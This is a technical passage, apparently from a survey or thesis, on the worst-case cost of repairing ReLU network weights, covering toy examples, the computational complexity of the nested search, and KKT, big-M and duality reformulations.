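If label 1 must lead by 0.1 and again only the output weights can change, the cost for x1 = 2 and x2 between 1 and 4 is 1 + 0.05/(4 − x2). It is 1.05 at x2 = 3, 1.5 at 3.9 and 6 at 3.99. From x2 = 4 onwards, both hidden units output zero, so changing the output weights has no effect and the cost is infinite. If the search considers only inputs that can be repaired, no input has the highest cost, because the cost rises without limit as x2 approaches 4.

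Two ways of writing the problem differ in how they treat inputs that no permitted change can correct. *On the Complexity of Linear Programs with Parametric Constraint Matrices* (Boveroux, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) compares them for nested linear programmes. If the outer problem maximises the inner minimum directly, an inner problem without a solution counts as +∞ and is therefore the maximum. If the outer problem instead requires the inner variables to be an optimal solution, any choice that leaves the inner problem without one is excluded from the search. The paper uses the first version to bound the inner value over the whole range. For repair, the second version would exclude exactly the inputs that cannot be corrected.

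Letting the output biases change as well removes the problem. At (2, 3.99) the cost then falls from 6 to about 0.06.

The cost can jump from a small value straight to infinity. This happens in the decoupled network of Sotoudeh and Thakur, in which a repair cannot switch units on or off. At x1 = 2 and x2 just below 4, h2 is barely on, and a hidden-weight change of less than 0.01 makes its value negative enough to give label 1 its lead. Just beyond x2 = 4, both units stay off whatever the change, so the cost is infinite.

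### Local maxima

This example adds a third label, with score v3 = 3·h1, to the toy network and returns to the box and to output-layer repair with ties accepted. Where x2 is small compared with x1, label 3 is the strongest rival of label 1, and the cost of making label 1 tie with it is (4·x1 − 5·x2)/(6(x1 − x2)). This cost is 2/3 along the bottom edge and falls as the ratio x2/x1 rises, reaching 0.6 when the ratio is 2/7. Label 2 then becomes the strongest rival, and the cost rises to 1 at (2, 1).

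A search that climbs in small steps from any ratio below 2/7, a region covering about 84 per cent of the box, ends on the bottom edge with an answer of 2/3. Yu and Gao show the same failure in a small network with two inputs, where gradient steps circle a local maximum because they are too short to leave the polytopes around it. They add that longer steps do not reliably fix the problem.

Failing inputs in a real network may also lie far apart. When Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair the collision-avoidance network, they kept finding further violations of the safety property through verification, and these were fairly distant from each other. A local search that starts near one could easily miss the others.

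Local maxima can remain even when the inner problem is simplified. Suppose that only the output biases may change, which is a narrower version of the repairs by Papusha and colleagues. As long as the activation pattern stays the same, x then affects only the constants on the right-hand side of each inequality. *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* (2026) treats linear programmes of this type with a single varying parameter.

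The cost of such a repair is a convex function of x, meaning that between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. This is because the minimum of a linear programme equals the maximum of a second one, called its dual, and here the dual's constraints do not contain x. The dual reaches its maximum at one of the finitely many corners of its constraint set, and the value at each corner is linear in x. The repair cost is the largest of these values, and a maximum of linear functions is convex and piecewise linear, as *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013) notes.

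Convexity makes minimisation easy because every local minimum is global, but it makes maximisation harder because every corner of the region can be a local maximum. For example, if a network copies ten inputs to ten outputs that should all be 0, and only the output biases can change, the L1 repair cost is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. When each input can range from −1 to 2, all 1,024 corners are local maxima, with repair costs from 10 to 20, and only one reaches 20. This problem is still easy because one can choose each input separately, but in a trained network the inputs interact.

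When the output weights may change, x also multiplies the unknowns, and convexity is lost too. Boveroux and colleagues study linear programmes in which a single number λ changes the coefficients of the unknowns. Moving an input along a straight line within one activation pattern produces a repair problem of this kind, where λ is the position on the line. In their example, with only two unknowns, the minimum value has low points near λ = −0.35 and λ = 0.4 and a local maximum at λ = 0. Solving the programme gives about −1.50 and −1.21 at the low points and about −1 at the local maximum.

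Even inside the box, the toy network's repair cost is neither convex nor concave. At (3, 0.5), halfway between (2, 0) and (4, 1), the cost is 0.467, which is above the average of the two ends, 0.444, so the function is not convex. At (2, 0.5), halfway between (2, 0) and (2, 1), the cost is 0.556, which is below the average of the two ends, 0.667, so the function is not concave.

For output-layer repair in the L∞ norm, the repair cost within each activation pattern's polytope is highest at a corner, provided that the hidden values are not all zero anywhere in the polytope. This is because the cost is the largest of several ratios of linear functions, one for each rival label, and each ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant along any straight line.

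The L1 norm does not have this property, because its cost depends on the largest hidden value. Suppose two hidden units output x and 2 − x while the deficit stays at 1. The L1 cost peaks at 1 when x = 1 and falls to 1/2 at x = 0 and x = 2. The L∞ cost is 1/4 throughout.

### Weight changes now multiply varying values

The reduction of a single-layer repair to a verification query works only because the input is fixed. If x can move within the box, the condition that output-layer changes w1 to w4 correct it becomes

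$$(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - 2x_2) + (w_3 - w_4)(2x_1 - x_2) \;\ge\; 2(x_1 + x_2)$$

This is linear in either the input or the weight changes when the other is fixed. When both are unknown, it contains products such as w1·x1, which a standard verifier cannot represent. In a deeper network, the values entering a later layer are piecewise linear functions of x, so every weight change in that layer multiplies the output of a smaller network.

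Even with a solver that accepts products, minimising over inputs and weight changes together would find only an input with the lowest repair cost, rather than the highest. Here that is any point on the bottom edge, where the cost is 1/3. Boveroux and colleagues make the same distinction for linear programmes. Two nested minimisations merge into one, but when the outer problem is a maximisation, the inner variables must remain optimal whatever the value of x. Finding one weight change that works at (2, 1) therefore does not establish that the repair cost there is 1, because every smaller change must also be ruled out.

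### Which input is worst depends on the settings

The table gives the cost at the four corners of the box under different definitions of the repair problem. In each row, the highest of the four corner costs is also the highest cost in the whole box.

| Weights that may change, norm and requirement | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights, L∞, tie accepted | 0.33 | 0.33 | **1** | 0.56 |
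| Output weights, L1, tie accepted | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1.43 |
| Output biases only, L∞, tie accepted | 2 | 4 | 3 | **5** |
| Hidden weights, L1, tie accepted | 1 | 1 | **1.5** | 1.25 |
| Hidden weights, L∞, tie accepted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden weights, L∞, lead of 0.1 required | **0.513** | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.505 |

If only the output biases may change, the hidden values do not affect the repair cost, so the input with the largest deficit is the most expensive to repair. If the hidden weights may change and the change is measured in L∞, every input in the box has the same repair cost. Requiring a small lead then makes (2, 0) the most expensive, although it has the smallest deficit of the four. The lead adds most to the cost where the inputs are smallest, because weight changes have the least effect there.

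In Evans and Tanner's exact single-layer formula, the repair cost depends partly on how far the layer's sums must move. They expect that distance to depend mostly on how far apart the classes are at that layer. Two classes can be close together in one layer and far apart in another, so the same input may have a high repair cost in one layer and a low one in another.

In a larger region, the required lead can change which input is more expensive to repair. With hidden-weight changes measured in L∞ and ties accepted, the input (2, 4) has a repair cost of 0, because both of its scores are already 0. If label 1 must lead by any positive amount, h1 has to switch on, which raises the cost to just over 1. The input (2, 1) has a repair cost of 0.5 or just over it in both cases, so it is the more expensive of the two only if ties are accepted.

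The domain of x probably matters most. Without limits on x, the search leaves the region where the network is useful. If only the output biases may change, the repair cost grows with the size of the input, and the repair cost at (400, 100) is 500. If the output weights may change and a lead is required, the search moves towards inputs near (0, 0) in the toy network, and towards blank or nearly blank images in an image classifier without biases.

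Limiting each pixel to its valid range doesn't exclude any of these images. The region has to exclude inputs with no right answer, because the repair cost measures the distance to a stated answer whether or not that answer makes sense.

### How irregular can the cost be in principle?

In general, there is almost no limit on how the value function of a bilevel programme can vary. This function gives the leader's result for each choice x, as ρ does in the repair problem. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) proves that any lower semicontinuous function that is finite on a closed set, and +∞ elsewhere, is the value function of some bilevel programme with infinitely differentiable objectives and only three follower variables. A lower semicontinuous function can drop suddenly at a point, but its value there is never above the limit of the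 values around it. It always has a minimum on a closed, bounded region where it is finite, but it may have no maximum.

To prove this, let F be the function to reproduce. The points on or above its graph form a closed set, so by a theorem of Whitney there is a smooth function h(x, y) that is zero on exactly that set. The follower minimises h², so every y at or above F(x) is optimal. Under the optimistic rule, the leader gets the lowest of these, which is F(x). The other two follower variables handle the inputs where F is infinite.

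Value functions can therefore be continuous but nowhere differentiable, or discontinuous at every rational number. Bolte and colleagues warn that methods resembling gradient descent may fail on such functions, no matter how smooth the two objectives are.

This result is a worst case over all bilevel programmes, not a theorem about trained networks. The proof chooses h freely to encode F and gives the leader and the follower different objectives, whereas in the repair problem they share one. A shared objective would make the value function continuous if the follower chose from the same closed, bounded set for every x, but the set of valid repairs changes with x. Even with a single objective, minimising y subject to h(x, y) = 0 would reproduce F if h could be any smooth function.

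The structure of the network limits how irregular ρ can be. The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise polynomial in its inputs and weights together, with finitely many pieces. If the region and the rule for correct outputs can also be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, then so can the repair cost in the L1, L2 or L∞ norm, by the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which Bolte and colleagues use for polynomial bilevel programmes. Such a function is smooth except at the boundaries between finitely many pieces, which rules out functions that have no derivative anywhere. It can still have kinks, jumps and infinite values, and the number of pieces may be enormous.

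Typical problems may also be better behaved than the worst case. In *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) consider twice-differentiable follower objectives with a finite polynomial description. Adding almost any linear term, however small, makes such an objective regular for nearly all x. Within each regular region, and under a further boundedness condition, the follower's local solutions form a fixed number of smooth branches. The best branch can still change as x moves, as the lowest-cost hidden-layer repair in the toy network does at x1 = x2. The result does not apply directly to that network, because ReLUs are not differentiable at zero and the follower must satisfy a constraint.

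## Computational complexity of the nested search

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, so the maximisation first has to be turned into one. For a given network, region X and threshold t, the question is whether X contains an input that no weight change smaller than t can repair:

$$\exists x \in X \;\; \forall \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < t: \quad f(x;\theta+\delta) \text{ is not acceptable for } x$$

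The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". The answer is yes if some input has a repair cost of at least t. Answering this question for different values of t in a binary search gives the worst-case repair cost to any desired accuracy.

### Why a proposed worst input is hard to check

Suppose someone claims that at (3, 4), every change to the toy network's hidden weights that makes label 1 tie has an L∞ norm of at least 0.4. One such change of size 0.3 would refute the claim, but proving it requires ruling out every change smaller than 0.4.

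A yes-or-no question is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this network mislabel any input in the region?" is in NP because a mislabelled input is such a certificate. A question is in coNP if every no answer has one. "Does every weight change smaller than t fail to repair this input?" is in coNP if weights have a fixed number of digits, because one successful repair smaller than t proves the answer is no.

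The nested question combines the two. Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all replies, a quick check succeeds?" The input x is the natural certificate for a yes, but checking it means answering a coNP question. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. If so, even a machine that solved NP-hard problems instantly could not solve Σ₂ᵖ-hard ones efficiently, as Marro and Lombardi (2023) explain in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*.

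A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The form ∃∀ suggests Σ₂ᵖ but does not prove that the problem is hard for that class, because the inner question may be easy.

### Results for neural networks

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the original proofs and showed that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. An input has a positive repair cost exactly when the network gets it wrong, so checking whether the worst-case cost is above zero is a verification query. The nested problem is therefore at least as hard as verification.

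Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking a ReLU classifier (finding a differently labelled input within a given distance of a starting input) is NP-complete. Choosing weights that make the classifier robust on even a single input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Like the repair problem, this second problem has the form ∃∀, but here ∃ ranges over weights and ∀ over inputs, instead of the reverse.

Marro and Lombardi also prove a theorem that is closer to resilience. It concerns a defence that flags any input whose label a small change could alter. To get past this defence, an attacker needs a mislabelled input that is near the original and keeps its label under every change of size up to ε. Deciding whether such an input exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Apart from the requirement to stay near the original, this is the decision version of resilience with changes to the input in place of changes to the weights.

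The proof encodes two truth values in each coordinate of the input. The first depends on which half of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the coordinate, and the second depends on whether the coordinate is in the lower or upper part of that half. A change of at most ε can move the coordinate between the two parts of the same half, but not into the other half. The attacker therefore fixes the first value, and the change to the input can set the second to true or false.

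All three theorems assume inputs with a fixed number of digits, as in most image formats. For real-valued inputs, Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether any input is robust is in Σ₂ᵖ, but leaves its hardness open.

### From a logical formula to a costly input

There appears to be no published hardness proof for the worst-case repair cost. However, a network that Wurm uses to study backdoors can be used to prove hardness for a restricted version in which only certain biases may change. Wurm does not consider this version.

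His network evaluates a logical formula made of clauses, such as (u or v) and (u or not v). Each variable is an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One layer computes the truth value of each variable and of its negation, the next computes whether each clause contains at least one true term, and the output counts the satisfied clauses. This count is exact for inputs of 0s and 1s. Any other input scores no higher than the input of 0s and 1s it rounds to.

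To turn this into a repair problem, let the inputs supply only the u variables. Each v variable becomes a unit whose bias starts at 1/2, and only these biases may change. The score of label 1 is the number of satisfied clauses. The score of label 2 is fixed at m − 1/2, where m is the number of clauses, and label 1 is correct everywhere. An input can then be repaired only by finding values of v that satisfy every clause:

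- If such values exist, moving each bias from 1/2 to 0 or 1 repairs the input, so its L∞ repair cost is at most 1/2.
- If none exist, at most m − 1 clauses hold whatever the biases are, so the repair cost is infinite.

In the example formula, u = 1 satisfies both clauses, and label 1 wins by 2 to 1.5 without repair. With u = 0, any value of v satisfies one clause and violates the other, so label 1 never scores more than 1 and the repair cost is infinite.

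An input therefore has a repair cost above 1/2 exactly when some choice of u makes the formula false for all v. Deciding whether such a u exists is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Approximating the worst-case cost to within any fixed factor is no easier, because the estimate would still distinguish 1/2 from infinity.

So far the region contains only inputs of 0s and 1s. If u can take any value between 0 and 1, then u = 1/2 makes both "u" and "not u" count as false. An input can then be impossible to repair even though the formula is satisfiable for both truth values of u. Wurm finds the same problem when a backdoor trigger (a patch of pixels that forces a particular label) can take real values, and he leaves the hardness of that case open.

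For repair, adding a term to the score of label 1 closes the loophole. The term is 2m times the sum of the coordinates' distances from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. It offsets any loss in the clause count from coordinates between 0 and 1, so an input with such coordinates is repairable whenever the input it rounds to is. The term is zero when every coordinate is 0 or 1.

The restricted problem also belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, because bias changes and inputs are added and never multiplied together. It is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete even on a continuous box. The same extra term also seems to work for real-valued triggers. This would settle Wurm's open question, so the argument deserves an independent check.

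Wurm points out that a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem cannot be solved with polynomially many verification queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If the argument above is right, the same limit applies to any exact method that solves the bias problem by calling a verifier.

### When the repair changes weights in several layers

The proof for biases does not cover repairs in which every weight may change, because such a repair could also change the clauses. Changes to several layers also multiply one another, and Wurm shows that this puts the problem in a different complexity class.

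The class is ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP and may be larger, since a solution can involve irrational numbers, which cannot be written exactly with finitely many digits.

Wurm studies faults in the memory that holds a network's weights and asks whether any fault within given limits can cause an unsafe output. This question is ∃ℝ-complete even if the units have no activation function, and even if each weight can change only within a very narrow range. His proof uses a single fixed input, so it also applies to the inner repair problem. It is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether weight changes within given limits can make the right label tie on one input of a ReLU network.

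The theorem assumes that each weight has its own limit, which may be zero, and that some weights are shared by two connections, as weights are in convolutional networks. Wurm leaves open the case in which no weight is shared.

Adding the search over inputs gives an ∃∀ question about polynomial inequalities, which belongs to the class ∃∀ℝ. No proof settles whether the full repair problem is complete for that class, and the likely answer can only be inferred from related problems. Wurm also places a repair problem at the second level of the hierarchy over the reals, but that problem is to decide whether one patch can fix a network without invalidating the rest of its safety case.

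### The Hausdorff distance

The Hausdorff distance, a standard measure of how different two shapes are, has nearly the same structure as the worst-case repair cost. Its directed version takes the distance from each point of a set A to the nearest point of a set B, and returns the largest of these distances:

$$\sup_{a \in A} \; \inf_{b \in B} \|a - b\|$$

The repair cost of x is also a distance, from the current weights θ to the nearest weights that give x an acceptable output. Unlike the Hausdorff distance, the repair problem has a fixed starting point, θ, and a target set that varies with x. The two match if A is the set of pairs (x, θ) for all x in X, B is the set of all pairs of an input and weights that give it an acceptable output, and the input is not allowed to change.

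In *The Complexity of the Hausdorff Distance* (2021), Jungeblut, Kleist and Miltzow study the distance between sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. They prove that deciding whether this distance is at most t is complete for a class of ∀∃ questions over the reals that allows only strict inequalities. Schaefer and Štefankovič show in *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) that also allowing non-strict inequalities gives the same class. The opposite question, whether the distance exceeds t, is therefore ∃∀ℝ-complete.

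Approximating the distance is also hard. Unless every problem in the class can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation even within certain factors that grow doubly exponentially with the dimension.

Even small cases can be laborious. For two degree-four plane curves, Jungeblut and colleagues describe a calculation that leads to a system of equations with 240 complex solutions. Only eight are real, and some of those must be discarded. General algorithms exist for questions with two blocks of quantifiers, including the repair problem for a ReLU network, but they are too slow even for an example of this size.

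The problem remains hard when the sets have flat sides. *Computational Aspects of the Hausdorff Distance in Unbounded Dimension*, a 2014 paper, proves that computing the Hausdorff distance between polytopes described by linear inequalities is NP-hard in the L1 and L2 norms. Its main theorem leaves the L∞ norm open.

These results make it plausible that the full repair problem is ∃∀ℝ-complete, but they don't prove it. In the hardness proofs, both sets can be chosen freely, whereas in the repair problem a network determines one of them.

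### What makes the problem easier

Bolte and colleagues prove that polynomial bilevel programming is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when the follower's only constraints are fixed lower and upper limits on each variable. This does not prove that repair is hard, because repair is a special case and could be easier.

Results for linear programmes are more detailed. The table, based on *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026), shows how the complexity changes when the number of variables at one or both levels is fixed.

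| Variables | No restriction | Fixed number for the leader | Fixed number for the follower | Fixed number for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Binary | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Integer | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time |

With continuous variables, the follower solves a linear programme, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and the problem stays in NP. Integer variables make the follower's problem hard too, which raises the whole problem to Σ₂ᵖ.

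Restricting the leader alone reduces the difficulty much less than restricting the follower does. In *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) show that continuous problems stay NP-complete even if the leader chooses a single number between 0 and 1. The follower's problem can be constructed to extract that number's base-3 digits, each of which encodes one truth value. By analogy, searching along a single line of inputs may still be hard, while allowing only a few weights to change may make the search much easier. The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a local optimum of such a bilevel problem, so the difficulty lies in finding the global one.

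In the binary row, the leader has k binary variables and so only 2^k choices. If k is fixed, one can try them all. Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to an NP oracle. In repair, a finite list of candidate inputs likewise removes the outer search, as with the 100 watermarks, and leaves only the inner problem for each candidate.

Restricting repair to the output layer simplifies the inner problem instead. The formulas for the L1 and L∞ cost then turn the whole decision question into a verification query, so it is in NP. If the region also lies within one activation pattern, linear programming finds the input with the highest L∞ cost in polynomial time.

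Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled networks have fixed activation patterns, so any single-layer repair is a linear programme. This lowers the complexity of the nested question to NP if inputs have a fixed number of digits, because one can check a proposed input by solving its linear programme and comparing the result with t. The outer search is still hard in general, since different inputs have different activation patterns.

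### Worst cases and typical networks

A hardness proof shows that some instances are difficult, but trained networks may not be among them. The network that evaluates a logical formula was built only for the proof. Marro and Lombardi make the same point about their own constructions, and add that average-case proofs would need assumptions about the training data and are very difficult to obtain. They still expect the gap between the levels to matter in practice, because logical formulas with ∃∀ quantifiers are much harder for existing solvers than formulas with ∃ alone.

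Their experiments show that heuristics can come close to solving an NP-hard inner problem. For over 2,000 images from each of two datasets, they used a pool of seven heuristic attacks and an exact solver to search for the smallest input change that alters the network's label. The heuristic distances were on average only about 2 to 5 per cent larger than the exact distances and tracked them closely. The networks were small, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, but the exact solver failed to establish the optimum for 12 per cent of the examples on one dataset and 16 per cent on the other.

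That is encouraging for the nested search, which mainly needs to rank inputs correctly. However, overestimates can mislead the search, as with 3M-DNN, so a small average error doesn't guarantee a good result. The experiments also measured changes to inputs, and heuristics for changes to weights may be less accurate.

Exact verification of ReLU networks can remain hard even after random noise is added to their weights. Soltanalian, in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), lets an adversary choose a network and then adds independent random noise to every weight and bias. No exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all such networks, unless every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm. Because an adversary chooses the original network, the result gives little information about how hard trained networks are to verify. Soltanalian also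 notes that difficulty varies substantially between the benchmarks used in verification competitions.

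## Rewriting two nested problems as one

Standard solvers accept one objective and a list of constraints, so a minimum inside a maximum must first be rewritten in that form. Grazzi and colleagues describe three ways to turn a bilevel programme into a single-level one. One can substitute the follower's solution as a function of the leader's choice, replace the follower's problem with its optimality conditions, or require the follower's result to be no worse than the best achievable. The last option does not help here, because the best achievable result is ρ(x), the function to be maximised. In a max-min problem, one can also replace the inner minimum with its dual, which is a maximisation. Some of these rewritings are exact, and others give only an upper or a lower bound on the worst-case repair cost.

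### Asking a verifier for a costly input

If only the output layer may change, the L∞ repair cost is the largest deficit divided by twice the sum of the hidden values. Goldberger and colleagues do not search over inputs, but this formula lets an ordinary verifier do so. For any threshold t above zero, ρ(x) ≥ t when some rival label j satisfies

$$d_j(x) \;\ge\; 2t \sum_i h_i(x)$$

Both sides are linear in the hidden values. Subtracting the right side from the left gives a number q_j, which one extra output unit can compute without any change to the hidden layers. The extra unit's weight from each hidden unit is the rival's weight minus the wanted label's weight minus 2t. An ordinary verification query can check whether any input in the region makes q_j at least zero, and one query per rival label is enough to determine whether any input needs a repair of size at least t.

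In the toy network, label 2 is the only rival, and the extra unit computes

$$q = (2 - 2t)\,h_2 - (2 + 2t)\,h_1$$

This example uses the same box as before, with x1 between 2 and 4 and x2 between 0 and 1, and accepts ties. At t = 1 the first term vanishes and q = −4·h1, so the condition holds only where h1 = 0. The only such point in the box is (2, 1). For any larger t, both coefficients are negative, so the condition holds only if both hidden units are off. But h2 is at least 3 throughout the box, so no point in it satisfies the condition. The worst-case repair cost is therefore exactly 1.

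Bisection finds the answer when it is not known in advance. One doubles t until the verifier returns "no", then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest t that returned "yes" and the smallest that returned "no". Starting from the interval 0 to 2, ten queries narrow it to a width of about 0.002. Stopping early still gives an upper and a lower bound, as it does in Goldberger and colleagues' binary search for single-layer repairs.

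If the solver can maximise q instead of only checking its sign, one can use Dinkelbach's method for maximising a ratio, which usually needs fewer steps. At the starting point (2, 0), the cost is 1/3. Setting t = 1/3 turns q into 4·x2, which is largest along the whole top edge of the box. Suppose the solver returns (4, 1), where the cost is 5/9. Maximising q again with t = 5/9 gives (2, 1), where the cost is 1. With t = 1 the maximum of q is zero, which proves that no input has a higher cost.

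The query can wrongly return yes at inputs where every hidden unit is off. At (2, 4), for example, the labels tie, so the input needs no repair, but q is zero for every t. Requiring the deficit to exceed a small positive number excludes such points. If label 1 must lead by some margin, yes is the correct answer at these points because their repair cost is infinite.

For the watermark network of Goldberger and colleagues, each value of t would take nine queries, each as large as any other verification query on that network. In the L1 norm, the condition becomes d_j ≥ t·h_i for every hidden unit i, and a verifier can also handle these linear constraints. The L2 norm is less convenient because, with two labels, the condition compares the deficit with the length of the vector of hidden values, and that length is not piecewise linear.

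### Replacing the repair problem with its optimality conditions

Many inner problems have no closed-form solution, but equations and inequalities can still describe their solutions. For a constrained problem, these are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. They introduce a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much the optimal value would change if that constraint became slightly stricter.

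Output-layer repair gives a small example. Let S be the sum of the hidden values, d the deficit against the only rival, and r the size of the weight change. A change of size r can close a deficit of up to 2Sr, so the inner problem is to minimise r subject to 2Sr ≥ d. Where d is positive, its KKT conditions are

$$2S\lambda = 1, \qquad 2Sr \ge d, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(2Sr - d) = 0$$

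The first condition, stationarity, balances the drawback of a larger r against its benefit. The last, complementary slackness, means that a constraint that holds with strict inequality has a multiplier of zero. At (2, 1), S is 3 and d is 6, which gives λ = 1/6 and r = 1. The single-level problem maximises r over x, r and λ together, subject to these conditions and to x lying in the region.

For a convex inner problem, every point that satisfies the KKT conditions is a global minimum. The converse needs a further assumption, called a constraint qualification. A common one is Slater's condition, which requires some point to satisfy all the constraints strictly. Without such an assumption, an optimal reply may have no multipliers, and the outer search would then miss the corresponding input. For example, minimising δ subject to δ² ≤ 0 has the solution δ = 0, but stationarity requires 1 + 2λδ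 = 0, which no λ satisfies at δ = 0. If all the constraints are linear, no further assumption is needed. With convexity and a constraint qualification, the rewritten problem has the same global optimum as the nested one.

Inputs that no permitted change can correct are an exception. No values satisfy their KKT conditions, so the search skips them. This matches the second of the two conventions that Boveroux and colleagues compare.

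If the inner problem is not convex, the KKT conditions also hold at repairs that are only locally minimal. The outer problem maximises the size of the repair, so it can select one of these instead of the smallest repair. Suppose the hidden weights of the toy network may change, the change is measured in L∞, and a tie counts as a repair. At (2, 0), lowering both weights from x1 by 2 brings the sum for h1 to −2 and the sum for h2 to 0. Both units are then off and the labels tie. Any slightly smaller change near this one switches h2 back on while h1 stays off, so label 2 wins again. This repair is therefore a local minimum of size 2, although the smallest repair has size 0.5.

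For every input in the box, the smallest repair has size 0.5, so a search that accepts local minima would overestimate the worst case by a factor of four. If the rewritten problem is solved to global optimality and the smallest repairs also satisfy the conditions, the result is an upper bound on the worst case.

### Binary variables and big-M constants

Complementary slackness requires a product to be zero, which linear solvers cannot express directly. The usual remedy is a binary variable s that selects which factor is zero:

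$$\lambda \le M_1 s, \qquad 2Sr - d \le M_2(1 - s), \qquad s \in \{0, 1\}$$

If s = 0, the multiplier must be zero, and if s = 1, the constraint must be tight. The constants M₁ and M₂, known as big-Ms, must be large enough not to restrict the factor that isn't forced to zero. A problem that is linear apart from its complementarity conditions then becomes a mixed-integer linear programme, which commercial solvers such as Gurobi can handle.

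Sugishita and Carvalho describe the geometry behind this encoding for bilevel linear programmes in which the leader's variables shift the follower's constraints but do not multiply the follower's variables. Each choice of which inner constraints must be tight gives a polyhedron, and the solutions available to the leader are the union of these polyhedra. With m inner constraints there are at most 2^m polyhedra, and solving a linear programme on each would find the optimum. A mixed-integer solver is designed to rule out most of the polyhedra without solving their linear programmes.

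The number of patterns grows quickly. Written out in full, an L∞ repair of the watermark network's output layer has 3,000 constraints for the limits on its 1,500 weights and nine for the rival labels. Each constraint needs a binary variable, which makes 3,009 before counting any for the ReLUs. The closed form makes all 3,009 unnecessary.

When a repair changes weights, S depends on the input, so 2Sλ and 2Sr are products of unknowns, which the binary variables do not remove. If only biases may change and the activation pattern is fixed, the coefficients are constants and the encoding is exact.

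A big-M that is too small makes the answer wrong without warning. In the toy box, λ = 1/(2S) reaches its largest value, 1/6, at (2, 1). If M₁ is set to 1/8, the constraints exclude every input with S below 4, including (2, 1). The solver then returns (7/3, 1) as the optimum, with a cost of 0.83 instead of 1. Weak hidden activity makes λ large and also tends to make repairs expensive, so a constant that is too small can exclude the inputs that the search is meant to find. If S can come arbitrarily close to zero in the region, no finite M₁ is large enough.

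A very large constant causes other problems. Solvers treat a binary variable as 0 or 1 when it is within a tolerance of that value, often around 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. With M₁ = 10⁶ and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, s can count as zero while λ is as large as 1. Large constants also weaken the bounds that the solver uses to discard patterns, which slows the search.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Kleinert and colleagues that checking whether a big-M is valid is, in general, at least as hard as solving the bilevel problem. Constants that are valid for one version of a problem may also be invalid for another. Sugishita and Carvalho found this gap in a published proof about moving a leader's constraint into the follower's problem with a penalty. The proof used constants from the original problem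 even though the penalty had changed the problem. In their counterexample, the original optimum is 0, but the penalised problem is unbounded however large the penalty.

For output-layer repair, a safe M₁ requires a positive lower bound on S over the region. A verifier can provide this bound by proving that the sum of the hidden values never falls below some positive number.

### Merging the levels by duality

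Duality replaces the inner minimum with a maximum, so that both levels pull in the same direction. In the small repair problem, take any λ ≥ 0 with 2Sλ ≤ 1. Every valid repair then satisfies

$$r \;\ge\; 2S\lambda r \;\ge\; \lambda d$$

so λd is a lower bound on the repair cost. At (2, 1), λ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.6, and λ = 1/6 gives the exact cost of 1. Choosing the best λ is the dual problem, and combining it with the search over inputs gives a single maximisation:

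$$\max_{x \in X,\; \lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda\, d(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2\,S(x)\,\lambda \le 1$$

The same step works whenever the scores depend linearly on the weight change, as they do for output-layer repair and for any single layer of the decoupled networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur. If the repair condition is Jδ ≥ d, where J and d depend on the input, then

$$\min_{\delta}\,\{\|\delta\| : J\delta \ge d\} \;=\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\{\lambda^{\top} d : \|J^{\top}\lambda\|_* \le 1\}$$

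The norm on the right is the dual norm, which is L1 for repairs measured in L∞, L∞ for L1, and L2 for L2. The formulation has no complementary slackness conditions, so it needs no binary variables or big-M constants to encode them. Inputs that cannot be repaired also stay in the search, because their dual problem is unbounded and correctly gives an infinite value.

For a non-convex inner problem, the dual optimum can be lower than the true minimum. This is weak duality, and it makes the merged maximum a lower bound on the worst-case repair cost. The toy network shows how large the gap can be. At (3, 4), suppose that the hidden weights may change and label 1 must lead by a tiny amount. A change of L∞ size r can raise the sum for h1 to 7r − 5 and lower the sum for h2 to 2 − 7r. The Lagrangian adds λ times the remaining violation to r:

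$$r + \lambda\left[\text{ReLU}(2 - 7r) - \text{ReLU}(7r - 5)\right]$$

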